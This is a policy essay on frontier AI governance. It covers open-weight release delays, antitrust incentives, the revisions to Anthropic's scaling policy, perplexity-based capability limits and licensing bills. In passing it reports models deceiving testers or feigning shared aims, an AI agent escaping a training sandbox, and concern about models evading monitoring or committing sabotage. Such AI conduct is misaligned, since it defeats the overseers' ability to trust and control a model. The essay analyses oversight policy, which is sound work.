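Others reply that weights are closer to machinery. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that people use source code to explain ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly instruct a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a law against transmitting dangerous weights would regulate what the weights do, and that courts have repeatedly upheld similar limits even on source code. This reply suits a capability rule, since a regulator has a stronger case for restricting a model because it can break into a power grid than because the regulator dislikes its political answers.

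Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether weights are legally speech but doesn't think lawmakers should wait for an answer. He wants First Amendment protections in any licensing system for weights, whatever courts eventually decide. The Supreme Court required such protections for film licensing in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), where it held that a state could make cinemas submit films for approval only if the censor had to justify a ban and decide quickly, and the exhibitor could get a prompt hearing in court. In other licensing cases, the Court has demanded clear standards that limit an official's discretion.

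A law on weights could follow the same pattern, with a public threshold, a deadline for the test, written reasons for a refusal and a quick appeal. These protections would also address part of the decentralizing camp's political fear, because an official could not quietly block a company that had displeased the government. If the present framework became compulsory, it would fall well short of this standard. Its benchmark is classified, an intelligence chief makes the decision, and the executive order says it gives nobody a right they can enforce in court.

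### When a model passes and when it fails

When an open model passes a worst-case test, the decentralizing camp gets lasting access to a valuable model, because nobody can recall the weights. The centralizing camp gets evidence that skilled testers tried and failed to make the model dangerous, but it has to accept that attackers may one day succeed with better methods and that the testers may have looked for the wrong danger. The order covers only cyber abilities, so a model could pass the NSA's hacking benchmark and still be able to explain how to make a biological virus.

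The outcome is more lopsided when a model fails. The centralizing camp gets the access controls it wants, although it still has to worry about theft and loss of control. The decentralizing camp gets very little, because the developer can keep using the model internally or supply it to a favoured government agency, while the rule prevents anyone else from holding a copy. Models that fail are also the ones most likely to give their owners an unusual amount of power.

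The rule could offer the decentralizing camp more if it also placed duties on whoever kept a model that failed the test. The developer might have to disclose how it uses the model internally, let outside researchers study it in a sandbox, and give competing companies access to its defensive abilities on equal terms. The June order takes a small step in this direction by giving trusted partners early access, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure. But the government and the developer choose those partners together, and a hospital or security company they leave out has no way under the order to challenge the decision.

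## Can a delay before open release satisfy both camps?

A developer whose model fails a capability test today might be able to publish it more safely later, after people have prepared for it. The developer would first give the model to defenders, such as software makers, power companies and vaccine researchers, and publish the weights after an interval. The delay would give the centralizing camp time to prepare, and the decentralizing camp would face only a temporary restriction.

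*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, argues for using this interval instead of trying to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation permanently. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb required less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. A permanent ban on models that can help a novice to engineer smallpox would likewise become more invasive and less effective every year.

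Toner calls the time before a dangerous ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". Governments can lengthen it by delaying open releases, or by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier so that defenders can start work sooner. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling who gets a capability becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that societies should also reduce the harm it does once it has spread.

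Many people in the centralizing camp may want something closer to a delay than what they argue for in public. When Toner presses people who call for nonproliferation, she often finds that they would settle for holding back open releases by a year or two. But she also finds that they worry at least as much about AI systems taking over as about misuse, and she doesn't claim that her strategy would prevent a takeover.

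### How long is the interval now?

For cyberattacks, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put the gap between leading open and closed models at four to seven months. The testers gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. The testers also gave models a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which they estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

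In tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months. It regards the network result as weaker evidence than the short-task results because the network test used fewer networks, none of which had active defenders. The institute also didn't try especially hard to maximize the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

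A later estimate of the lag is slightly longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis by Alexander Barry for the research group Epoch AI, found that the newer GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The two groups used different tests, so the longer estimate doesn't show that the gap has started to widen.

These months are useful only if defenders need no more time than that. The shortfall is simple to calculate:

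shortfall = time defenders need − time before open models catch up

Suppose defenders need nine months to find and fix the software flaws a new model can exploit, and 24 months to develop and distribute a countermeasure to a biological threat.

| Threat | Time defenders need (assumed) | Lag of open models | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 9 months | 4 to 7 months | 2 to 5 months |
| Biological attack | 24 months | 4 to 7 months | 17 to 20 months |

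The biological row is doubly uncertain because it uses a lag measured for hacking, and UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber tests.

If developers gave defenders each new model three months before selling it, the cyber shortfall would shrink to between zero and two months, and the biological one to between 14 and 17 months. A law could try to cover the rest by making developers wait before publishing the weights of equally capable models. It would work only if every developer with such a model waited, including foreign ones that might ignore the rule.

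### What a delay can and cannot cover

A delay works best against a danger that defenders can remove with a known amount of work. For example, a software company that learns of a flaw can write a patch, which protects customers who install it from attacks through that flaw. Even then, nine months may be too short. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities in October 2026 that strained the people who respond to cyberattacks. He takes the strain as a sign that the system is working, but expects the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

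In biology, defenders may not have to wait for a vaccine. An attacker with good instructions still needs laboratory access, materials, equipment and practical skill, as the Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* points out. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences. If governments could make this screening universal within a year, a one-year delay would provide real protection even if a vaccine took two. It would still leave more risk than a two-year delay, because a vaccine would help if someone got past the screening.

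Attackers may also learn to do more with models they already have. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before others had access to a similar model. According to the R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got comparable results within weeks by running several older open models in parallel on the same code. Their task may have been easier because Mythos had already examined that code. Still, the episode suggests that people can sometimes get similar capabilities from other models while a new one is held back.

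Someone also has to decide who counts as a defender. The organisations in Project Glasswing got a head start, but a small hospital or the volunteers who maintain free software might be left out. The July letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', but most defenders would have to wait along with everyone else. They would be worse off than before if an attacker stole the model or built an equivalent during the delay.

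Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, has proposed widening access in stages rather than on a fixed date. According to SmarterX, the company would begin with monitored access through its own servers and move towards publishing the weights only when the evidence supported it. This is safer than a fixed date because defenders may fall behind schedule. However, it gives up the decentralizing camp's main gain from a delay, the assurance that the restriction will end.

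### Antitrust protection in exchange for open models

A company has little reason to publish a model that customers are still paying for. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, written by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer for the Manhattan Institute in October 2026, proposes a legal incentive. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and the leading AI companies have asked Congress for a safe harbour that would protect them from liability when they cooperate on security. Under the proposal, any company that claimed this protection would commit to releasing capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

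The companies would gain legal room to work together on safety and on preventing the theft and distillation of their newest models. In return, they would give up exclusive control of older models, which they now keep closed partly because they fear distillation. The public would lose some antitrust protection but gain a steady supply of American models that anyone could run. Gupta, Fuller and Speer expect hosting companies to compete on price, as they already do with Chinese models, and think regular releases would let other developers plan ahead.

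In their summary, the three call for a predictable schedule but don't say how long it should be or who would set it. If each company chose its own date, it could wait until the model had almost no commercial value. Congress could write one interval into law, but nine months might be long enough for a hacking tool and far too short for a model that helps people make biological viruses. A regulator could set the interval case by case, but that would give it the power to favour some companies. Congress could limit that power by setting a default interval and allowing extensions only for a named danger, with published reasons.

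The companies would accept this exchange only if the protection were worth more to them than the models. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks the companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. If he is right, they could get much of what they want without publishing anything.

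A lawsuit may have made the protection more valuable. Four consumers are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI development (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said his company would not wait for one.

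The government could also buy open models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes that it promise to pay American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. The government would pay only on delivery and take no stake in the companies. This plan needs no antitrust exemption, but Hedlin estimates that it would cost tens of billions of dollars.

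### Is an old model safe, and is it still useful?

A model that can guide a novice through making a virus can still do so two years later, so a delay helps only if defenders use the time. The Manhattan Institute's proposal addresses this by also requiring an evaluation, which would have to be a worst-case test using the newest tools and training methods.

The decentralizing camp worries, conversely, that a model old enough to be safe will be too weak to limit anyone's power. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) shows how much difference a new model can make. With their safeguards switched off, both Astra models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. If OpenAI published Sol's weights, businesses could run a capable model themselves, but they would still lack an ability that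 OpenAI has.

Models released on this schedule would also have to compete with the open models people can already download. UK AISI estimates that open models generally lag closed ones by four to eight months, so an American model released after nine months could be weaker than free Chinese ones. Some customers would still prefer the American model because, as the Manhattan Institute notes, independent testers have found Chinese models easier to hijack. A shorter delay would make the releases more useful but give defenders less time, and in the cyber example no single delay serves both aims well.

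*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) instead proposes requiring companies to publish much smaller versions of their largest models after a set delay. Researchers could study the small version to learn how the large one works, since many findings carry over between sizes. This would help outsiders check a company's safety claims while giving them little of the large model's power.

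### When a model never passes

Some models may fail every evaluation. Lambert warns in his newsletter, Interconnects AI, that the US government could ban or indefinitely delay open models meaningfully stronger than GLM-5.2. Part of the centralizing camp thinks evaluations are worthwhile only if they can lead to permanent refusal. MacCarthy argues in Tech Policy Press that mandatory reviews will be ineffective unless governments ban the dangerous models that fail them.

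A deadline would prevent endless testing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed framework in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, must evaluate models before release, but developers may release them if it doesn't finish in time. The institute points out that the effectiveness of such a rule depends on CAISI's capacity to keep up. Missing the deadline would be a bigger problem for open models, because CAISI might find a danger only after the weights had been released.

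The exchange also gives companies a reason to want their models to fail the evaluation. A company that would rather not publish could put little effort into making a model safe for release, let it fail, and keep both the model and its antitrust protection. Congress could prevent this by making the protection depend on actual releases. A company whose model failed might have to publish a weaker version without the dangerous ability, or lose the protection until it had something it could release.

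### Could the companies form a cartel?

Companies can share information about attacks and stolen models without agreeing on how much AI to sell or when to sell it. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the big developers approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would also let them slow development together. An agreement to slow down could reduce the risk of an accident, but it could also protect the leaders from competition, and outsiders would struggle to tell which purpose it served.

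Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. But senators sought to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

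Scheduled open releases would limit the damage from a cartel, because customers could switch to the published models if the companies raised prices too far. This works only while those models are good enough to replace the paid ones. If the companies also coordinated their releases, they could all publish as late as the law allowed, so that no open model competed with their newest products. A safe harbour would therefore have to exclude agreements on prices, release dates and the pace of development, and require each company to make its commitments separately. That would protect competition but rule out the joint slowdown that some in the centralizing camp consider the best reason to let the companies cooperate.

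## Do if-then commitments hold when the condition is met?

A developer can also make an if-then commitment, promising in advance that if a model has a specified capability, specified safeguards must be in place, and that it will delay its work if they aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. He hoped companies would try such commitments voluntarily and regulators could later enforce the ones that worked.

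### One tripwire from test to delay

Karnofsky calls the capability that activates an if-then commitment a tripwire. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six, covering chemical and biological weapons, persuasion, hacking and the automation of AI research. He looked for dangers with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. He left out dangers that developers could easily remove, since they could do so as soon as the dangers seemed plausible.

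A model reaches one of the six tripwires if it can advise a malicious non-expert well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon.

In the ideal test, researchers would recruit capable people with no relevant training and give them basic laboratory equipment. One group would also get the model, while the other would have only search engines and textbooks. The researchers would count how many people in each group built and released a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky describes substitutes. Volunteers could attempt equally difficult laboratory work on a harmless microbe. A human expert could also play the part of a future model and advise novices by chat, which would show where they most need help. Testers could then turn the transcripts into quick automated questions.

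In 2024 most testers asked models questions about chemistry and biology. A model that fails such questions is unlikely to be a good weapons adviser, so these tests can rule out danger while models are weak. Once a model passes them, testers learn little about how dangerous it is. Karnofsky therefore wants developers to prepare "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could run within about a year. If a model guided an amateur through a safe task as hard as making a chemical or biological weapon, its developer should assume that it may well be able to help someone make the weapon too.

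The developer would then have to offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined attacker from getting the advice, and test this by having a skilled team try to get past the protections. It would also have to store the weights so securely that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them, which rules out publishing them.

A developer that cannot do both must not deploy the model or even store it. But a company that has finished training a model is already storing it, so Karnofsky expects that the company would probably have to pause development earlier, when tests showed the model approaching the tripwire.

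### A bargain between people with different forecasts

Karnofsky presents the commitment as a compromise between people who expect the dangerous ability soon and people who think it is far off or will never come. Both can accept it without agreeing on whether or when the ability will arrive, because the first group expects to get strong safeguards before long and the second expects the commitment to require little more than some tests.

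An if-then commitment suits members of the decentralizing camp who doubt the danger, because it restricts almost nothing they do today and they don't expect it ever to restrict more. It offers less to those who accept the danger but distrust the companies, because the developer can still use a model that nobody else is allowed to have, as it can under a capability rule for open release.

An if-then commitment is also easiest to keep while nobody has to act on it. As a model approaches the agreed threshold, the skeptics who accepted the commitment face a real burden for the first time, and the company that must bear it is usually the one testing the model.

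### What the companies promised

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. OpenAI graded its models from "low" to "critical" in four risk categories. It promised not to deploy a model that remained above "medium" after safeguards, and not to develop one further if it remained above "high". Google DeepMind's framework was looser because it named dangerous capability levels but let the company choose the safeguards case by case.

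In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from several countries agreed to publish frameworks of this kind before the next summit, in France in early 2025. They included Meta, Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, which all publish open models. All sixteen promised to define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep the risk below that level. However, each company would set its own thresholds, and no authority could penalise one that broke its promise.

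The best evidence that if-then commitments can change a company's behaviour comes from May 2025, when Anthropic activated its "ASL-3" safeguards, meant mainly to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It did so even though it was unsure whether its models had passed the relevant threshold. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to build better classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content, though this is the company's assessment of its own policy. Anthropic also describes the burden as reasonable, so the episode shows that a developer will accept a moderate burden to keep its word, but not whether it would give up a leading model.

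### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic had already loosened one condition in October 2024. Under the original policy, a model that could copy itself and keep operating without human help would have triggered stronger safeguards automatically. The revised policy made this ability a "checkpoint", which would prompt more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic may have been right to conclude that the level of ability it first chose didn't require the stronger safeguards, but it was judging a limit on its own conduct.

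The larger change came in February 2026 with version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The previous version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following the stricter recommendations unilaterally.

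| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Company plans, plus stricter recommendations for the industry |
| Does the promise depend on competitors? | No | Partly |
| When does the company promise to delay? | Whenever its safeguards fall short | In two competitive situations |
| What must it have for future models? | The safeguards required at each safety level | A convincing argument about the remaining risk |

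Both situations involve a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic for now defines as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one, measured at the pace of 2018 to 2024. In the first, if Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk or until it loses its lead. In the second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs.

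Anthropic does not promise to delay in the case between these two situations, a close race against a careless competitor. The centralizing camp fears that race most. Anthropic wrote that the problem had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also committed to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead mainly by citing the risks its competitors already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent its public mission, must both approve. In April, it also let the trust request outside reviews of the risk reports. The policy has kept changing since, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

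### Why it changed, and what critics reply

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If it paused while others continued, the least careful companies would determine the pace of development, and it would lose the chance to do safety research on the strongest models. It also found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those results don't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models become available before such studies end.

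Some of the safeguards may also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites RAND, an American research organisation, which judged that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in by the time models became this capable, but found that politicians had shifted their focus to growth and competitiveness. It also came to see fixed lists of controls for future models as "overly rigid", and now asks what argument a developer should be able to make about the remaining risk.

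Critics reply that if the company meant to stop only if its competitors did, it could have said so in 2023, when competition was already well known. People reasonably read the promise as unconditional. Anthropic acknowledges in its own text that the earlier policy applied regardless of what other developers did, which supports the critics. In its defence, the company had always called the policy a living document. It also considered and rejected keeping the old wording while quietly defining the higher safety levels so that they were easy to reach.

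Announcing the change is better than hiding it, but doesn't help anyone who relied on the original promise. A legislator who saw no need for a law in 2024 because the leading companies had agreed to stop themselves would have had to reconsider. Anthropic was not the only company to change its commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

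### Have models already met the conditions?

Some people who fear a catastrophe think developers should have halted already. They argue that a cautious person writing if-then conditions in 2020 would surely have required companies to pause if an AI deceived people or pretended to share its makers' aims. Models have since done this, or come close, and development has continued. These critics want companies to act as though they had signed such conditions, and to pause until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and the companies have installed them. They would pause as soon as a system looked potentially dangerous, whether or not it had clearly met a condition.

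People do get used to each new ability and move the threshold, and the exercise guards against that. But hardly anyone promised to act on these conditions. Karnofsky's six tripwires and the thresholds he quotes from the three companies' frameworks are all abilities, whereas deception is a behavior. A company that carried on after a model deceived its testers was therefore not breaking those commitments.

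Version 3.0 contains a related threshold for AI systems with enough access, independence and ability to deceive that they could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later global catastrophe. Anthropic plans to describe such systems' abilities, tendencies and monitoring in its risk reports. It expects to be able to argue that they won't commit sabotage, but gives no guarantee. The plan for this threshold includes no promise to stop.

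Of the conditions Anthropic did promise to act on, weapons advice led to new safeguards and self-copying became a checkpoint. The critics have a weak case if they mean that companies broke their word on deception, but a stronger one if they mean that companies chose conditions they could accept and kept the right to change them.

OpenAI reported that it paused training and testing of its strongest models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". So a company can halt when it is alarmed enough. An if-then commitment should also let outsiders know beforehand what will make the company halt and what it must fix before it resumes.

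### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a much broader condition in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards to pass each limit.

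OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A tester gives the model a passage it hasn't seen and records the probability, p, that it assigned to each word fragment that actually came next. The average of −ln p is the model's loss, and

perplexity = e^(average loss)

If a model gives every correct fragment a probability of one in eight, its loss is about 2.08 and its perplexity is 8. A model that gives each one a probability of one in four has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. Lower scores are better, so a limit would be a score that developers agreed not to go below.

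Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He published OpenAI's own scores even though they showed competitors where the company stood. Under his plan, companies would adopt common limits and stay within each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. This is an if-then commitment with a numerical condition, which would remove much of the ambiguity that Anthropic met in its biology tests.

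The measure has also kept tracking progress while many standard tests have become obsolete, as Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. It reflects better training methods, which a compute threshold misses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one measure among several.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but pointed out that loss covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It does not cover reinforcement learning, the second stage, which teaches the model skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems.

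In the figures he used, reported in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also warned that developers could cheat by adjusting training to make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model, with almost no downside. Even honest developers would have a reason to focus more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their makers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its own reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its skill at evading monitoring, and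 how much it speeds up AI research.

Those additions would make the limits harder to evade, but they would bring back the problem of measuring skills, which limits based only on loss avoid because testers can measure loss precisely. Skill at evading monitors is as hard to measure as skill at advising a bomb maker, and a model that is good at evading monitors may hide that skill.

The safeguards are vaguer still. OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair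 for now, since a developer could endorse both principles without changing its plans.

### Voluntary promises and laws

Voluntary commitments have some advantages for people who favor decentralized control. They give no official the power to stop a developer, and they do not bind small companies that have not signed them. Outsiders also learn more about the strongest models from published frameworks and risk reports.

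In exchange, the camp has to trust the companies it fears. Anthropic addresses that fear in version 3.0 by recommending that, if AI can automate the work of top research teams, developers restrict what their own employees can do with it, "up to and including the company's CEO". But this is one of the recommendations that Anthropic won't commit to following unilaterally. At that threshold, Anthropic itself plans to keep records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people or AI systems.

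Shared limits on capability could spread power if they made leaders wait while others caught up. According to Lorica, however, Anthropic warned that companies could use the time to find better ways to train models. A leader held at a limit might then end the wait with a larger lead.

Mink reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that Pachocki had asked in September for mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice go less far. They have begun to require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, but they leave much of the content to the companies. Punishing companies for breaking their own frameworks would make their promises firmer, but would also give them a reason to promise less.

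If a law set the conditions, it would bind the largest companies along with everyone else, and they could not rewrite the conditions when a competitor was catching up. Supporters of centralized control see this as the main advantage of such a law over the current policies.

Supporters of decentralization would gain a public rule that they could challenge in court. But once a model reached the tripwire, open developers could not publish it, and closed developers would need security that few can afford. Anthropic suggests sparing smaller companies unnecessary paperwork, but a small company's model is just as dangerous as a large company's if it can help a novice build a weapon.

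Lawmakers could make the exchange fairer by adding a tripwire based on a company's power. If one company had a model that could automate AI research and no competitor was close, the law could require that company to restrict even its own executives' access to the model. This condition is plausible, since Anthropic already treats that situation as a reason to delay for safety.

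## Is licensing a few frontier developers a middle path?

Under a licensing scheme, a regulator decides whether a developer has met the legal conditions for frontier models, and the developer needs the regulator's permission before going ahead.

Lawmakers decide which developers must apply for a licence, usually by setting a threshold for compute or company spending, both of which a regulator can check in advance. The applicant then submits test results, a security plan and an account of how it will prevent misuse. A licence may allow a company to work on frontier models, start one large training run, or release one finished model. The regulator can suspend the licence if the company fails an inspection, hides an accident or breaks the conditions. Developers below the threshold need no permission and can publish their models' weights.

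Licensing looks like a middle path because it avoids the outcome each camp fears most. Supporters of centralized control get a short list of supervised developers and an official who can stop a release. Supporters of decentralization avoid a single national project, since several companies would still compete under a public law. The usual model is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new medicine before anyone can sell it. For the AI Now Institute, an American research group, the attraction is that companies would bear the burden of vetting their systems before the public uses them.

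### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), published in June alongside Amodei's essay, proposes rules for developers of models that take more than 10²⁵ operations to train. The rules would apply only to those that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

These developers would test their models for the four dangers in Amodei's essay, which include biological weapons and automated AI research, and publish a summary of the results. They would report on their overall risk at least every six months and report critical incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 15 days. They would also have to regularly engage an independent evaluator, give it access to their most capable models and let it publish a review.

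Anthropic gives lawmakers several options for blocking dangerous models. An agency could act if it found one of four violations:

- The developer did not complete or publish a required report or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the work properly.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found that a model, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.

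The agency could then fine the developer or bar it from deploying further covered models until it corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could make the developer restrict a model already in use.

This amounts to approval of models, with no formal cap on the number of firms. Any company could enter the market and train a model without a licence. The framework is also looser than Amodei's example, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly passengers in it. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer in good standing could release a model without waiting for official approval, but it could not keep releasing models for long if its evaluations went badly.

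Amodei's essay left open how the law would prevent political favouritism, and the framework offers some answers. Congress could require the agency to go to court for any penalty. In cases of imminent danger, the agency could impose temporary measures, which would lapse unless a judge upheld them. Congress could also allow the agency to act only on the listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. And it could require equal standards for equally capable models, with a fast appeal for any developer that felt singled out.

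An agency confined to listed violations could do nothing about a danger that government scientists knew of but the evaluator had missed. These limits are also optional, because Anthropic invites lawmakers to mix and match them. Congress could adopt the blocking power and leave out the protections.

Anthropic would also limit federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws. It would accept preemption only if the federal law were at least as strong as its own proposal, and only for specific functions such as testing for catastrophic risk and licensing evaluators. States could keep regulating AI in other ways, and a company that complied with the federal rules could still be liable under state law. States could therefore hold developers accountable even if the federal regulator were weak, but they could not step in on frontier testing itself.

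### Khanna's agency

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, has proposed a much stronger regulator. In a post on 10 September, Khanna (2026) called for a federal agency like those that regulate nuclear power and airplanes, and for criminal penalties for releasing a model without certification. Later that month he gave CNBC a summary of a planned bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, described in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026).

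| | Anthropic's framework | Khanna's planned bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply? | Developers above the compute threshold and a revenue or spending threshold | Frontier developers, with a focus on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI |
| What needs a licence? | Nothing, but an agency could block models after a violation | Training and deployment |
| What about models that improve themselves? | Developers test for automated research | A ban until federal safeguards exist and the agency approves |
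| Who inspects? | Evaluators that the developer engages | Auditors inside each laboratory who report to the agency |
| What are the penalties? | Fines that scale with global revenue, and blocked releases | Criminal penalties for staff who disable safeguards or knowingly deploy an unauthorised system |
| Must developers carry insurance? | No | Yes, before releasing a model |

Khanna's proposal to license training would cover models that a company never releases. Anthropic's framework covers such models mainly through reporting, since its penalties concern deployment. However, a training licence requires officials to decide who may build a model before they have any test results for it. A government could use that power to choose which companies will lead the field in two years.

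The insurance requirement would also give private insurers power over who can release a model. Insurers have little experience to draw on when pricing an AI catastrophe, and a large company could offer them more assets and a longer record than a new one. If no insurer would cover a startup, it could not release its model, even with the agency's approval.

Khanna told CNBC that he drew on talks with AI safety nonprofits, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rather than on requests from AI executives. His account counters the suspicion that the industry wrote its own rules, but supporters of decentralization may still wonder whether anyone represented open developers.

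An even stricter bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would require developers to submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before building a model and to get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Development of advanced AI would stop until the department had written its rules.

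### How a licence can create an oligopoly

None of these proposals caps the number of companies, but requiring approval could still produce a licensed oligopoly, a market in which only a few firms are allowed to build or release frontier models.

Compliance costs are one cause, because many of them do not grow with the size of the business. If testing, security and reporting cost $50 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 10 percent of it on compliance, while a company with $20 billion would spend 0.25 percent. Flat fines have the same effect. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, reproduced by Congress.wiki, sets a minimum fine of $1 million for each day of violation. A year-long violation would cost the smaller company at least 73 percent of its revenue, while the same minimum would be less than 2 percent of the larger company's.

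Some of the money spent on compliance may not improve safety, and a rich company can afford that waste. Amodei warns, from Anthropic's experience with its own policy, that a rigid list of requirements could lead a company to spend 95 percent of its compliance effort on things that turn out to matter very little.

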